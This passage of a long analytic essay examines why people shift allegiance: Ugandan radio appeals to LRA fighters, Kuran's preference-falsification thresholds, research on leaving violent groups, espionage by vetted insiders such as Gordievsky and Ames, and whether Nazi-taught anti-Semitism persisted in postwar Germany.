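2. They divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and calculated from the terrain how much of each square every signal reached.
3. For each square and year they added up the hours of appeals from all stations, weighted by coverage.
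4. They compared each square with itself over time, controlling for distance from the antennas, the weather and crop prices, to see whether more broadcasting went with more returns and less violence.

They also invented stations at random locations and found no effect from these, or from the real stations' news, sermons and entertainment.

*Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, attributes 297 of the 2,073 returnees in the data, or about one in seven, and roughly 1,151 fewer deaths to the broadcasts. The working paper had estimated 520 extra returnees. The estimate fell by almost half between versions, so it depends heavily on how the researchers model what would have happened without the broadcasts, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

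Small amounts of broadcasting had almost no effect. In the working paper's estimates, more than an hour a day across a whole square raised the number of returnees by about 6%. The broadcasts might only have changed where people surrendered, since some programmes named safe places to do it. The economists looked for spillovers between areas and found no strong evidence of them.

The fighters responded to information about the terms of leaving. The belief account could claim this result because they responded to information, but the broadcasts did not have to refute Kony's claims to spiritual power. A fighter who still thought Kony was a prophet could respond to the news that the army would not shoot defectors. The amnesty had existed since 2000, so a new antenna changed only the offer as fighters understood it, which is the *H* in the calculation above.

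When a mother says on the radio that she will take her son back, she makes a promise in front of her neighbours, which makes his welcome more certain as well as telling him about it. She may also make him homesick, so that he wants to go home more, whatever he expects to find there. Armand and colleagues distinguish between messages that change what fighters believe and messages that change what they want, but say they cannot separate the two. They also cannot separate practical announcements from emotional ones, because stations usually broadcast both.

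The effect of longer broadcasts doesn't settle the matter either. Even if fighters needed to hear about the amnesty only once, men who keep moving and seldom control a radio are more likely to hear a message that stations repeat for an hour a day. A cleaner test would add a new benefit, such as a guaranteed place in school, in areas where fighters already knew about the amnesty. Any extra departures would then be a response to the better offer rather than to news of the amnesty.

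Crop prices provide a partial test of this kind because they change what fighters could earn as civilians without exposing them to any message. When the world price of cotton rose, the broadcasts worked better in cotton-growing areas, as the bargain account would predict if higher prices raised farm pay. But the broadcasts worked less well when the price of groundnut oil rose, although groundnuts are also a crop, and the economists could not determine why the effects were opposite. They had also chosen cotton and groundnut oil from a long list of products because these two best predicted deaths in the conflict. The results show that economic conditions mattered, but not that fighters were comparing wages.

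How far an offer persuades listeners depends on how much they trust whoever makes it. Invisible Children, an American charity that helped to build the stations, reports that recent escapees credited the messages with helping them decide to leave. But they said they preferred to surrender to American troops because they were afraid of the Ugandan authorities. The charity has an interest in the success of its own programme, but it seems to have little to gain from reporting this fear.

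Whether these fighters "defected" is debatable. Ross, in *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict*, found that people working on the LRA conflict often blurred categories such as defection. A boy who runs away after two weeks in captivity has escaped from a kidnapper and broken no allegiance. Someone who served for years and once wanted to stay is closer to a defector, but the count of returnees includes both.

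### When everyone hides the same doubt

According to the working paper, the broadcasts mainly increased departures by one or two people at a time, not by larger groups. This is unsurprising because the army killed people for disloyalty, so a fighter who wanted to leave could not safely ask others to come with him.

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolutions on this difficulty. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person holds. In his model, a person deciding what to say in public weighs his reputation and his integrity. Reputation means the rewards and punishments that others attach to his stated view. Integrity matters because pretending is unpleasant, and more so the further his stated view is from what he thinks. The person ignores his own effect on the outcome, since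 one voice among millions makes almost no difference.

Open dissent becomes less costly as more people join in. In a simplified version of the model, the penalty is 10 points when nobody else dissents and falls in proportion to the share *S* of people who already do. A person for whom pretending costs *c* points will speak out when

10 × (1 − *S*) < *c*, or *S* > 1 − *c* ÷ 10

If a person loses 3 points by pretending, he waits to speak until more than 70% of people have spoken, and if he loses 6, his threshold falls to 40%. Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to explain riots, in which joining becomes safer as the crowd grows.

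Small differences between thresholds can have very large effects. Following Kuran's reasoning, take two groups of ten people. Each number is how many others must already be dissenting openly before that person will:

- Group A: 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10
- Group B: 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

In both groups, one person dissents whatever the others do. Nobody else will join a single dissenter, so both groups look almost unanimous. Then the second person in each group has a bad experience with an official, and his threshold for joining falls from two dissenters to one.

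In group A, the second person joins the first dissenter. Two dissenters are enough for the third person to join, three are enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in open opposition. The last person would need ten others, so he never joins. In group B, the second person also speaks out, but the third needs to see three dissenters and there are only two, so the protest stops there.

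The groups differed by one point in one person's threshold. Neither an observer nor the members themselves could have told the groups apart beforehand. Afterwards, group A's collapse would look inevitable, because nine people would be describing grievances they had never mentioned before.

Kuran's main example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. The Soviet Union backed him until the last few weeks. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran later applied the theory to the fall of the East European communist governments in *Now out of Never*, arguing that citizens who hid their dislike of those governments had misled one another about how weak the governments were.

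The surprise is good evidence that public support was a poor guide to what would happen, but weaker evidence that people had been hiding their views all along, because many may have changed their minds during the months of protest. What they said afterwards cannot settle this, because once Khomeini had won, Iranians who had sincerely supported the Shah had a strong reason to claim that they never did, and the theory itself predicts that many would. Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance because people conceal them.

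The theory applies less easily to groups that expel dissenters. A demonstrator who goes home remains a citizen, and his neighbours can still count him among the dissenters. When a Jehovah's Witness says that he no longer believes, the congregation shuns him. No open dissenters remain inside, so the next doubter faces the full penalty again. Ten members who might have split a congregation by speaking out in the same week might instead leave one by one over ten years.

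This may be why leaders object more to doubters talking to one another than to doubt itself. Closing a journal like *The Reasoner* could keep doubters from reaching their thresholds, even though it would not change anyone's mind about Stalin.

### A safe way out

Members of violent groups may be killed for trying to leave, or imprisoned if they get out. CREST reviewed research published after 2017 on leaving such groups. Its reviewers screened more than 83,000 documents, found 95 reports that met their criteria, and judged 29 good enough for full analysis. They concluded that people who leave are always disillusioned with something, whether their comrades, the strategy or daily life in the group. Members must also see a safe and permanent way out, offered by someone they trust.

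That person may be a relative or friend as easily as an official. In five of the articles, fear for their own safety deterred people from leaving or put them at risk of returning, and the reviewers recommend that exit programmes include physical protection. They also found that people often disengage in prison, despite its reputation for making extremists. Prison separates a prisoner from his group, gives him time to think and brings him into contact with exit programmes. This supports the ties account about as much as the bargain account, since imprisonment changes a prisoner's company and his prospects at the same time.

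Parenthood has a similar double effect. A father who still believes in the cause has more to lose from a prison sentence, and he also has a new attachment to his child. The review found that parenthood may lead people to give up violence but keep the ideology.

The finding about opportunity is limited evidence because anyone who has left a group must have had some way to leave. To show that opportunity made the difference, researchers would also need to study equally disillusioned members who had no safe way out, to see whether they stayed, and members who had one but didn't use it. The reviewers say that, with one notable exception, the research rarely used comparison groups, and that nobody yet knows how much each cause matters. The radio study is valuable partly because it did not depend on leavers' memories.

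An amnesty is the most direct way for a government to create such an opportunity, and more than 27,000 former combatants returned home under Uganda's. Zitha, Pinheiro and colleagues (2024), in *Recruitment, Affiliation, and Disengagement Among Men in Terrorist Organizations*, report that leaders and others in positions of trust are less likely to leave unless they get something in return, such as amnesty or protection from reprisals. They have usually spent more years in the group, have more status in it and face longer prison sentences if they leave. Uganda's amnesty excluded the LRA's most senior commanders, and the International Criminal Court indicted several of them. These commanders therefore had the least reason to leave, even though their departure could have ended the war.

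## Why trusted insiders and intelligence officers change sides

Uganda's amnesty invited fighters to leave a group that had taken most of them by force. Intelligence services instead choose among applicants, investigate their finances and friendships, train them, swear them to secrecy and keep checking them until they retire. A trusted insider is someone an organisation has vetted this way and given access to what it protects. An insider who passes secrets to an enemy risks decades in prison or, in the Soviet Union, risked execution. If selection, training and surveillance could make an allegiance permanent, they should do so among these insiders.

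Some of the most famous spies never had the allegiance they seemed to betray. Kim Philby was already working for Moscow when he joined British intelligence in 1940, and Cuban intelligence had recruited Ana Montes before she became an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Burkett notes in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the people they were deceiving repeatedly promoted them both. Philby stayed loyal to the Soviet Union for almost thirty years among colleagues who were working against it. That is hard to explain if allegiance depends on the company a person keeps, though he did have Soviet handlers and a few fellow spies to confide in.

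Most Americans known to have spied against the US seem to have taken their jobs in good faith. In Project Slammer, US intelligence agencies interviewed imprisoned spies at length. They found that spies usually did not consider espionage until they already held a position of trust, according to *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016).

### How rare betrayal is

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, about three a year. It is the fullest public count and comes from a US defence department research centre that the government founded after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for almost two decades.

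To turn this into a rate, one needs the number of people who could have betrayed secrets. Wilder (2017), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, gives the number of active top secret clearances in 2015 as 1,220,678. Of the 67 people in Herbig's data who began spying in 1990 or later, 44% held no current clearance. That leaves about 37 people with clearances over 26 years, or 1.4 a year. If the number of top secret clearances had been the same throughout, the yearly rate would be

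1.4 ÷ 1,220,678 ≈ 1.2 in a million

or about one person in 28,000 over a thirty-year career. Some of the 37 held only lower clearances, which makes this estimate too high, while spies whom nobody has caught make it too low. But even if the authorities had missed nine spies out of ten, the career rate would be only about one in 2,800.

Such a low rate does not show that everyone else is deeply loyal, because fear of prison and the difficulty of finding a safe buyer would also keep it low. An officer who has lost all faith in his service can also resign and take another job, and counts of spies do not include resignations.

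The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Charney (2010), in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, says that spies have almost always been discovered because someone from the other side brought information about them. If so, the sample overrepresents people who spied for services that later had defectors. Herbig is encouraged by the decline in long spying careers. Of those who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began in 1990 or later. But her data end in 2015, so someone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years, and someone who began in 1995 and was still undetected would not be in the data at all.

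### What moved 209 Americans

Researchers at the centre read press reports, court papers and books about each case and recorded one or more motives for each person. Money made up 41% of the motives recorded for people who began before 1980, 45% for those who began in the 1980s and 28% for those who began later. Divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as a commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States, made up 17%, 14% and 22% for the same three groups.

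These percentages are shares of motives, not of people. The researchers recorded an average of 1.5 motives per person in the earliest group and 2.0 in the latest, so the share of any one motive could shrink even if just as many people had it. Dividing Herbig's counts by the number of people gives a different picture:

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, share of all motives | 41% | 45% | 28% |
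| Money, share of people who had it as a motive | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Money, share of people who had it as their only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties, share of all motives | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Divided loyalties, share of people who had it as a motive | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Divided loyalties, share of people who had it as their only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |

Money still played a part in more than half of recent cases, only a slightly smaller share than in the early Cold War. The exception was the 1980s, when many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets and failed. The rise in divided loyalties, however, is larger than it appears from the shares of motives.

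Herbig attributes that rise partly to a wider range of offences, so it does not mean that vetted insiders have become less attached to the United States. Classic espionage, in which someone gives protected defence information to a foreign government, fell from 95% of cases in the 1980s to 78% afterwards. The later cases include more people who broke export controls, leaked to the press or acted as unregistered agents of a foreign government. Some of these people never had access to secrets. Others kept an attachment to their country of birth, much as Nationalist soldiers in the Korean camps had an older allegiance to go back to.

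About 60% of the recent group volunteered, usually by contacting an embassy, so in most cases no foreign recruiter had to talk them out of their loyalty. Of the 27 who were recruited, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and relatives or friends recruited the other 11, about one in six of the whole group.

Herbig also reports that 68% of the recent group received no payment, though the figure covers only the 50 people whose payment is known. Being unpaid does not mean they didn't want money. Across all three periods, half of the unpaid were caught before they had passed anything. Jeffrey Charlton, for example, an engineer who retired from Lockheed angry about his terms, took Navy secrets with him and tried to sell them for $100,000 in an FBI sting. Only about a quarter of the unpaid had acted for another country or cause and had not sought money.

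The Walker family shows that the effect of personal ties can be uncertain. According to Wilder, John Walker recruited a friend, his brother Arthur and his son Michael. Michael said after his arrest that he had mainly wanted to be like his father. Walker also offered his daughter "a great deal of money" to take a communications post in the Army. She refused, and refused again when he asked after she had left the service. Both children were offered money, so neither the family tie nor the offer can by itself explain why only Michael agreed.

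### Trouble before the offence

A person may have a motive for years without acting on it. Herbig says the decision to spy often has two stages, in which a personal problem grows over some months and then a smaller event triggers the act. In an example she takes from the psychologist Terry Thompson, a man who is barely coping with a divorce receives one more lawyer's bill.

An appendix to Herbig's study counts such problems among all 209 people. In the six months before they began:

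- 68 people (33%) were reportedly having trouble with debt, and 22 (11%) had been financially irresponsible.
- 36 (17%) seemed greedy to people who knew them.
- 20 (10%) had marital problems, 20 (10%) had begun an affair, and 19 (9%) had gone through a separation or divorce.
- 13 (6%) had moved, 11 (5%) had become engaged or married, and 10 (5%) had a new partner.
- 7 (3%) had lost a relative or close friend, and 5 (2%) had received a diagnosis of terminal illness.

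Events that seem to have triggered the act itself were much rarer in the records. Sixteen people (8%) faced an immediate financial crisis, sixteen had a conflict at work or with another person, five went through a separation or divorce, and two faced a threat to themselves or their family.

Some people appear in several of these categories, so the percentages cannot be added together. They are also probably too low, because newspapers and courts often did not record an obscure spy's marital problems. The more serious problem is that there are no figures for loyal colleagues. Debt and divorce are common, and without those figures nobody can say how much more common they were among the spies.

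Even a real difference in debt rates would be of little use for predicting who will spy. Suppose 15% of loyal people with top secret clearances have debt trouble, less than half the rate among the spies. That is about 183,000 people. If 40 of their colleagues were going to spy and a third of them had debt trouble, an investigator who interviewed everyone with debt trouble would meet one future spy for every 14,000 loyal employees. Debt may well have helped to cause the betrayals, but it can't be enough on its own.

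Wilder argues that an insider changes sides only when a personality flaw, an acute crisis and an easy opportunity coincide. The flaws she describes include thrill-seeking, self-importance and immaturity. One of her cases is William Kampiles, who joined the CIA in 1977 at 22. He wanted to run agents abroad, but the agency put him on a watch desk, where he clashed with his supervisor. When he pressed for a transfer, the CIA formally told him that he had to stay for two years. He took a secret satellite manual, resigned, and sold it to the Soviets in Athens for $3,000. He imagined that the CIA would then see his talent and use him as a double agent. A letter he wrote to a former colleague about his Soviet contacts led the FBI to him.

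Kampiles betrayed the CIA's secrets while he still wanted very much to belong to it. He said later that he had not felt anti-American or anti-CIA, and his letter makes this believable, because a man who had turned against the agency would hardly have written to it hoping for a job.

### Four explanations

Recruiters explain why people spy with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (mainly blackmail) and ego. Charney and Irvin trace it to the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. They object that it comes from conventional wisdom, not research, and that the categories are too broad, since a person may want money or embrace an ideology to feed his ego.

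MICE also omits personal ties. Ideology fits the view of allegiance as belief, and money and compromise fit the view of it as a bargain. According to Charney and Irvin, Michael Walker testified that he spied for the money and to please his father, and MICE covers only the first motive. It also doesn't account for the West German secretaries who gave documents to East German agents who had courted them. In 1992, researchers at the centre where Herbig later worked added "ingratiation", the wish to please another person, as a motive, along with disgruntlement and thrills. Herbig counted ingratiation among the motives of 22 of the 67 most recent offenders.

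Burkett thinks money explains less than recruiters suppose. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, began selling secrets to the CIA in Vienna in 1953 to support both a wife and a mistress. He had about five years of extra income before the Soviets shot him, and Burkett doubts any payment was worth that. But people decide based on what they expect to happen, and Wilder reports that many captured spies had been certain they would never get caught. The CIA officer Jim Nicholson began spying after his colleague Aldrich Ames was arrested, believing he could do better.

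In place of MICE, Burkett recommends six principles of influence from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- Reciprocation: people feel they should return a favour.
- Authority: they defer to those who seem to have rank or expertise.
- Scarcity: they want something more when they may soon lose the chance of it.
- Commitment and consistency: after a small step, they tend to take further steps that fit with it.
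- Liking: they agree more readily with people they like.
- Social proof: they look to what others in their position are doing.

A workshop host could use all six of the influence principles that Burkett applies to recruiting spies to win over a guest. Burkett's approach in effect treats a spy's new allegiance as one that a handler instils, starting with a first favour. That may explain why an agent carries on for years, but it is less useful for explaining why a volunteer walks into an embassy before any handler has spoken to him.

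The psychiatrist David Charney attributes the first step into spying to a single cause, "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person." Spying gives such a man a way to prove his worth and strike back at those who overlooked him. This works for a while, but he ends up lonely, frightened and dependent on his handler. Charney divides the spy's career into ten stages, from early experiences that make a person sensitive to failure, through the crisis and recruitment, to brooding in jail. Because remorse and dormant periods come before arrest, he thinks governments could persuade some spies to confess by offering the right incentives.

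Charney drew the idea mainly from three men: the FBI agents Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen, and Brian Regan, who had worked in Air Force intelligence. As a consultant to their lawyers, he could visit each man for up to two hours a week for a year. Few researchers have had such access, and he also studied most other publicly known American cases of the past century. But all three men were in custody, which could itself explain why they felt like failures. It is also nearly impossible to rule out such a feeling in anyone, because it is hidden and each person defines failure for himself. Many people who have felt like failures also stay loyal. His theory is most useful for explaining cases in which the money seems too small to justify the risk.

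The critical-path model spreads the causes more widely. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers looked for a common pattern behind hostile acts by insiders, including sabotage and attacks on colleagues as well as espionage. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* sets out the model's parts:

1. A person brings some predisposition to the job, such as a psychiatric problem, earlier violations or risky associates.
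2. Stress at home or at work raises the risk.
3. His behaviour changes in ways that others can see.
4. The organisation ignores the behaviour or responds in a way that makes things worse.
5. He prepares and carries out the act.

Risk rises along this path, but people can leave it at any point, and its parts don't have to come in that order. A reprimand can be both a poor response by the organisation and the next source of stress, as Kampiles's two-year notice probably was.

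The model is useful because it counts the employer among the causes of betrayal, and an organisation can change how it handles a recruit's complaints even though it cannot change his childhood. Its weakness is that its category of stress is too broad. Herbig cites a related list of stressors that includes births, promotions and retirement as well as bereavement and dismissal. Most employees experience several of these within a few years, so investigators who look back from a betrayal will nearly always find one.

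### Oleg Gordievsky

Few people can have been better prepared to be loyal to the Soviet state than Oleg Gordievsky. His father served in the NKVD, the forerunner of the KGB, and his elder brother was already a KGB officer when Oleg joined in the early 1960s.

By his own account, he lost his belief in the Soviet system gradually. As a student he was in East Berlin in August 1961, when the Wall went up, and he saw how badly people wanted to get out. In 1966 the KGB posted him to Copenhagen under diplomatic cover. He found Denmark free and prosperous, and could read books there that the Soviet Union banned. In August 1968 Soviet tanks crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, and he turned against the system for good. He called his wife and denounced the invasion on a line he assumed Danish security officers were tapping, hoping a Western service would notice.

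Nothing came of the call. An officer of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, sounded him out only during his second posting to Denmark, and in 1974 he began to pass it secrets. At first he refused payment. He continued for eleven years, including during a posting to London, where by 1985 he was due to head the KGB station. That May the KGB called him back to Moscow. Its officers drugged and questioned him but let him go while they continued to investigate. In July he gave MI6 a prearranged signal, and its officers drove him over the Finnish border in the boot of a car. His wife and two daughters had to stay behind until 1991.

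The belief account explains much of this. What he saw and read turned him against the Soviet system, and he acted on that conclusion even though staying loyal would have benefited him more. But his colleagues in Copenhagen could see the same city and hear the same news from Prague, and most of them kept serving the KGB. Information changed his mind only in combination with something in him that they lacked, which the belief account does not identify.

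The personal-ties account fits his case less well. His father, brother, colleagues and wife all belonged to the world he betrayed, and he hid his spying from his wife. His first marriage was unhappy and he was living abroad, so his ties may have been weaker than they looked. Still, it is hard to find a quarrel or a loss that came before the change in his beliefs.

The bargain account explains when he acted better than it explains why he lost his loyalty. Six years passed between Prague and his first work for MI6 because he had no safe way to offer himself. He fled to the West only when staying was likely to kill him. By then he had been working against the KGB for at least eleven years, so his escape does not mark the end of his allegiance.

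The MICE framework only classifies Gordievsky's motive as ideology. Charney's theory and the critical path fit him poorly, since his career was going well and he had no known debts. A defender of Charney's theory could argue that his first marriage gave him a private sense of failure, but could say the same of almost any divorced officer. Much of the story comes from Gordievsky himself, who naturally preferred to appear principled, but his long service to MI6 at great risk and his initial refusal of money make his account easier to believe.

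### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA as a young man, as his father had done before him. By the mid-1980s he drank heavily, had a mixed record as a recruiter of agents and was getting divorced. He was in debt, and the woman he planned to marry had expensive tastes. He also held a counterintelligence post that gave him access to the names of the CIA's Soviet agents. His betrayal then went in steps:

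1. In April 1985 he offered information to the Soviet embassy in Washington for $50,000, to avoid bankruptcy. He meant to do it once. Burkett says he was selling information about people whom the CIA suspected of being double agents. A *New York Times* reporter whom Wilder quotes says that he named two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI.
2. The KGB paid. Victor Cherkashin, its counterintelligence chief at the embassy, made no threats. In his memoir, Cherkashin recalls telling Ames that his safety was the KGB's one concern and that it would follow any rules he set.
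3. Cherkashin then asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing who might inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote down a list of names.
4. By that summer he had given away nearly every important Soviet source he knew of. The KGB arrested many of them and executed several. The speed of it frightened Ames, since the losses were bound to make the CIA look for a traitor.
5. He kept spying until his arrest in 1994, and received an estimated $2.7 million.

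Debt explains his first betrayal well but the later ones poorly, because if $50,000 was enough to avoid bankruptcy, the crisis was over once the KGB had paid. By then, though, he was a criminal whom any well-placed Soviet source might expose. Wilder notes that he chose to name the people who could have warned the Americans about him. On this reading, fear for his own safety, as well as greed, led him to betray far more than he had planned. In the investment model's terms, each delivery added to his investment in the crime, and so to what he would lose by stopping.

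Cherkashin's handling fits Burkett's principles closely. He did Ames a favour before asking for anything more, made himself likeable, and presented each further betrayal as consistent with the first. But this account comes from Cherkashin's own memoir, and a retired recruiter has good reason to remember the conversation as more skilful than it was.

Ames's high opinion of himself also mattered. He told the *New York Times* in 1994 that he did not believe he had been affecting the security of the United States or the safety of its people. That belief would have left him little reason to keep secrets, but it is unclear whether he held it in 1985 or needed to believe it afterwards, when people had died because of him. Ideology explains little here, since he denied that seeing espionage as a dirty game had motivated him and showed no sign of having become a communist.

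The critical path fits Aldrich Ames best of the four, since it covers his drinking, his debts and his employer's failures. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified material on a New York subway train, and the CIA later gave him one of its most sensitive posts anyway. After 1985 he bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash and drove to work in a $40,000 Jaguar on a salary of less than $70,000. Yet Wilder warns that such signs become obvious only in hindsight. Most of the CIA's other heavy drinkers with troubled marriages never sold secrets.

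Ames's loss is harder to identify than Gordievsky's. Ames had no new cause and no change of heart that he could date. Perhaps he had stayed loyal before 1985 mostly because of his salary, habit and the lack of any reason to do otherwise, and nobody could have known this until his debts tested his loyalty.

### Officers whom Moscow called home

Single cases like these can't show how often a given trigger leads to defection. Groups of officers who faced the same event at about the same time are more informative. Kevin Riehle's *Soviet Defectors* (2020) covers Soviet intelligence officers who fled between 1924 and 1954, and treats those who left during the purges of the late 1930s as a separate group.

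In the late 1930s Stalin's secret police arrested and shot many of their own officers, and an order to return to Moscow could lead to execution. Genrikh Lyushkov, who ran the secret police in the Soviet Far East, crossed into Japanese-held Manchuria in June 1938 after receiving such an order. A month later Alexander Orlov, the senior Soviet intelligence officer in Spain, was ordered to board a Soviet ship in Antwerp, but he fled to North America with his wife and daughter. In 1954, after another purge, Vladimir Petrov, who worked at the Soviet embassy in Canberra, defected to the Australian authorities in Sydney because he feared that Moscow would link him to the fallen secret police chief Lavrenty Beria.

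These departures fit the bargain account. The officers had known for years what their service did to other people, and many had helped do it, but they left when it was about to do the same to them. Orlov also tried to bargain, promising to keep his secrets if Moscow spared him and his relatives. He never told the Americans what he knew about Philby.

Other officers reacted differently to the same purge. Ignace Reiss, who worked in Western Europe, wrote to the party leadership in July 1937 to break with Stalin, returned his medal and declared his support for Trotsky. Soviet agents murdered him near Lausanne in September. He believed he was leaving Stalin for the sake of communism, so his allegiance to the cause helped end his allegiance to the service.

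Theodore Maly, a former Hungarian priest who had been one of Philby's handlers, obeyed his recall that same summer although, according to Orlov, he expected to die. The authorities shot him the following year. Faith, a sense of honour or despair could each explain his return. Many other officers also went home, some no doubt hoping that their records were clean enough. They left no memoirs, so the accounts of those who fled make fleeing seem more common than it was.

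Western services now advertise for volunteers. The CIA released a Russian-language video in 2023 that appealed to officials' unease about their country, and in 2025 it published Mandarin videos about Chinese officials who fear the next purge. MI6 opened a dark web portal that same year for people who want to contact it. Much of this material explains how to get in touch without getting caught, so it changes people's opportunity to spy more than their motive. Wilder (2017) argues in *Why Spy Now?* that the internet has affected opportunity most.

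The appeals resemble the radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army, but researchers cannot evaluate them in the same way because viewers choose whether to watch and the agencies do not publish how many useful replies they receive. An official who answered would hide it, so the public might not learn that an appeal had worked until he was arrested.

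## What remains after the institution or the membership ends

Gordievsky and Ames turned against services that were still paying and watching them. In other cases the institution ended first, as when the Nazi state collapsed in 1945 and when East Germany joined the Federal Republic in 1990. Each time, new authorities closed or took over the schools and youth organisations that had taught people what to think. People who leave a surviving group are in a similar position, because the group no longer controls what they read or whom they meet.

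The four accounts predict different things once this upkeep stops. If indoctrination remade the person's mind, the allegiance should last. If the allegiance rests on ties or on a bargain, it should fade when the companions or the rewards are gone. If it is a belief, it should last until its holder learns something that contradicts it. The best evidence on whole populations comes from Germany, where someone born in Leipzig in 1930 saw two official creeds collapse.

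### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used a national survey from 1996 and 2006 to find out whether the beliefs the Nazis taught had outlasted the regime. Their sample covered 264 towns and cities and included only people whose parents and grandparents were German. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they scored 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three claims: that Jews have too much influence in the world, that they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and that they exploit their status as victims for gain.

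About 4% of Germans met this standard. Among those not born in the 1930s, 3.6% did. People born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics. Older people may be more prejudiced regardless of what their schools taught them, so a comparison with others born before 1950 is fairer. That comparison reduces the gap to 3.9 points, which is still too large to attribute to chance. The 1930s generation also scored higher on average across a wider set of seven questions, so the difference was not confined to a few fanatics.

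The Nazis taught about race in every school subject, and 45 of the 105 pages in the Hitler Youth's official training handbook dealt with it. Voigtländer and Voth found that the effect was no larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members, and they conclude that schools and youth organisations accounted for most of it. They argue by elimination because schooling reached children everywhere and left no untaught group for comparison. Children born in 1939 had barely started school when the regime fell, so they must have picked up any such views mostly at home or later.

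Men born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under the Nazis but, unlike women born in that decade, were no likelier than average to be committed anti-Semites. This is probably because the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and did not live to be surveyed. Voigtländer and Voth support this explanation by showing that fewer men of that age survived into the sample from places with more anti-Semitic activity. But for deaths to explain the result, committed anti-Semites would have to have died at a much higher rate than other young men. For example, if 100 of 1,000 young men were committed anti-Semites, and the war killed 70% of them but only 25% of the others, 30 of the 705 survivors would be committed anti-Semites. That is about 4%, close to the figure for the whole population.

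The study measures a hatred that the regime taught, not loyalty to the regime. A man could despise Hitler for losing the war and still agree with all three claims. The surveys also cannot show how much that hatred had faded by 1996, because nobody asked these people the same questions in 1945. If 30% of them would have qualified as committed anti-Semites then, their excess over the rest of the population has shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 6, halving roughly every 26 years. If only 10% would have qualified, it has hardly shrunk. Either way, more than nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites when surveyed.

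Some of those people may have been hiding their views because anti-Semitism had become taboo. If people who grew up after the war hid theirs more carefully, part of the gap between generations comes from how open people were about their views.

### Places that were already prejudiced

Long before Hitler, Germany had parties whose main aim was anti-Jewish policy. Voigtländer and Voth sorted towns into thirds by how well these parties had done in six national elections between 1890 and 1912. Nearly 8% of modern respondents were committed anti-Semites in the third where the parties had done best, compared with just over 2% in the third where they had done worst.

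Nazi teaching also had more effect in the second kind of place. If *v* is the percentage of the vote that the anti-Semitic parties won before 1914, their estimates imply that

extra committed anti-Semites among people born in the 1930s ≈ 4.3 + 0.4 × *v* percentage points

compared with other generations in the same place. The excess was therefore about 4 points where the parties won nothing or put up no candidate, and about 8 points where they won a tenth of the vote. An earlier working paper, Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, found a much weaker effect on people who grew up in areas with strong support for left-wing parties.

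Voigtländer and Voth put this down to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits what one already thinks. On this account, a boy who had heard his grandfather complain about Jews was readier to believe his teacher. But people born after 1945 were also more anti-Semitic in these towns than elsewhere. A child who learned the lesson in such a town in 1938 may therefore have spent the next fifty years among neighbours who half agreed with it. The old election results cannot show whether children there believed the lesson more strongly or were just contradicted less afterwards.

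Some findings in the working paper suggest that neighbours influenced whether these attitudes lasted. Millions of ethnic Germans had fled from the East, and after the war the authorities sent them wherever housing was still standing. The link between votes before 1933 and attitudes today is weaker in towns that took in many of these refugees, and stronger among people whose families or friends agree with one another about foreigners. So private people in many places were probably still passing on anti-Semitism after the state stopped teaching it in 1945.

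The Allies stopped the teaching, vetted newspapers, rewrote school curricula, and made citizens visit concentration camps and watch films of what had happened there. If contrary information were enough to end such beliefs, these measures should have ended them. The bargain account doesn't explain why the beliefs persisted either, because holding anti-Semitic views no longer brought any reward.

Voigtländer and Voth also compared the occupation zones, since each power ran its own programme. They found less anti-Semitism in the former British and Soviet zones than in the American and French ones, even after accounting for each area's past voting. Voigtländer and Voth think the British did well because they concentrated on major offenders and seemed fair, whereas investigating and punishing much of the population bred resentment. Failed deprogramming may have backfired for a similar reason.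 However, the zones also differed in religion, industry and much else, and four zones are too few to separate the effects of policy from the effects of these differences.

### East Germans and the state

The second collapse, East Germany's, allows a comparison with a milder attitude. In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) estimated that it would take one to two generations for East Germans to stop expecting more from the state than West Germans did.

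In the manuscript version, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) derive this figure from a large household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to answer that the state should provide all or most of it. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that pace, it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

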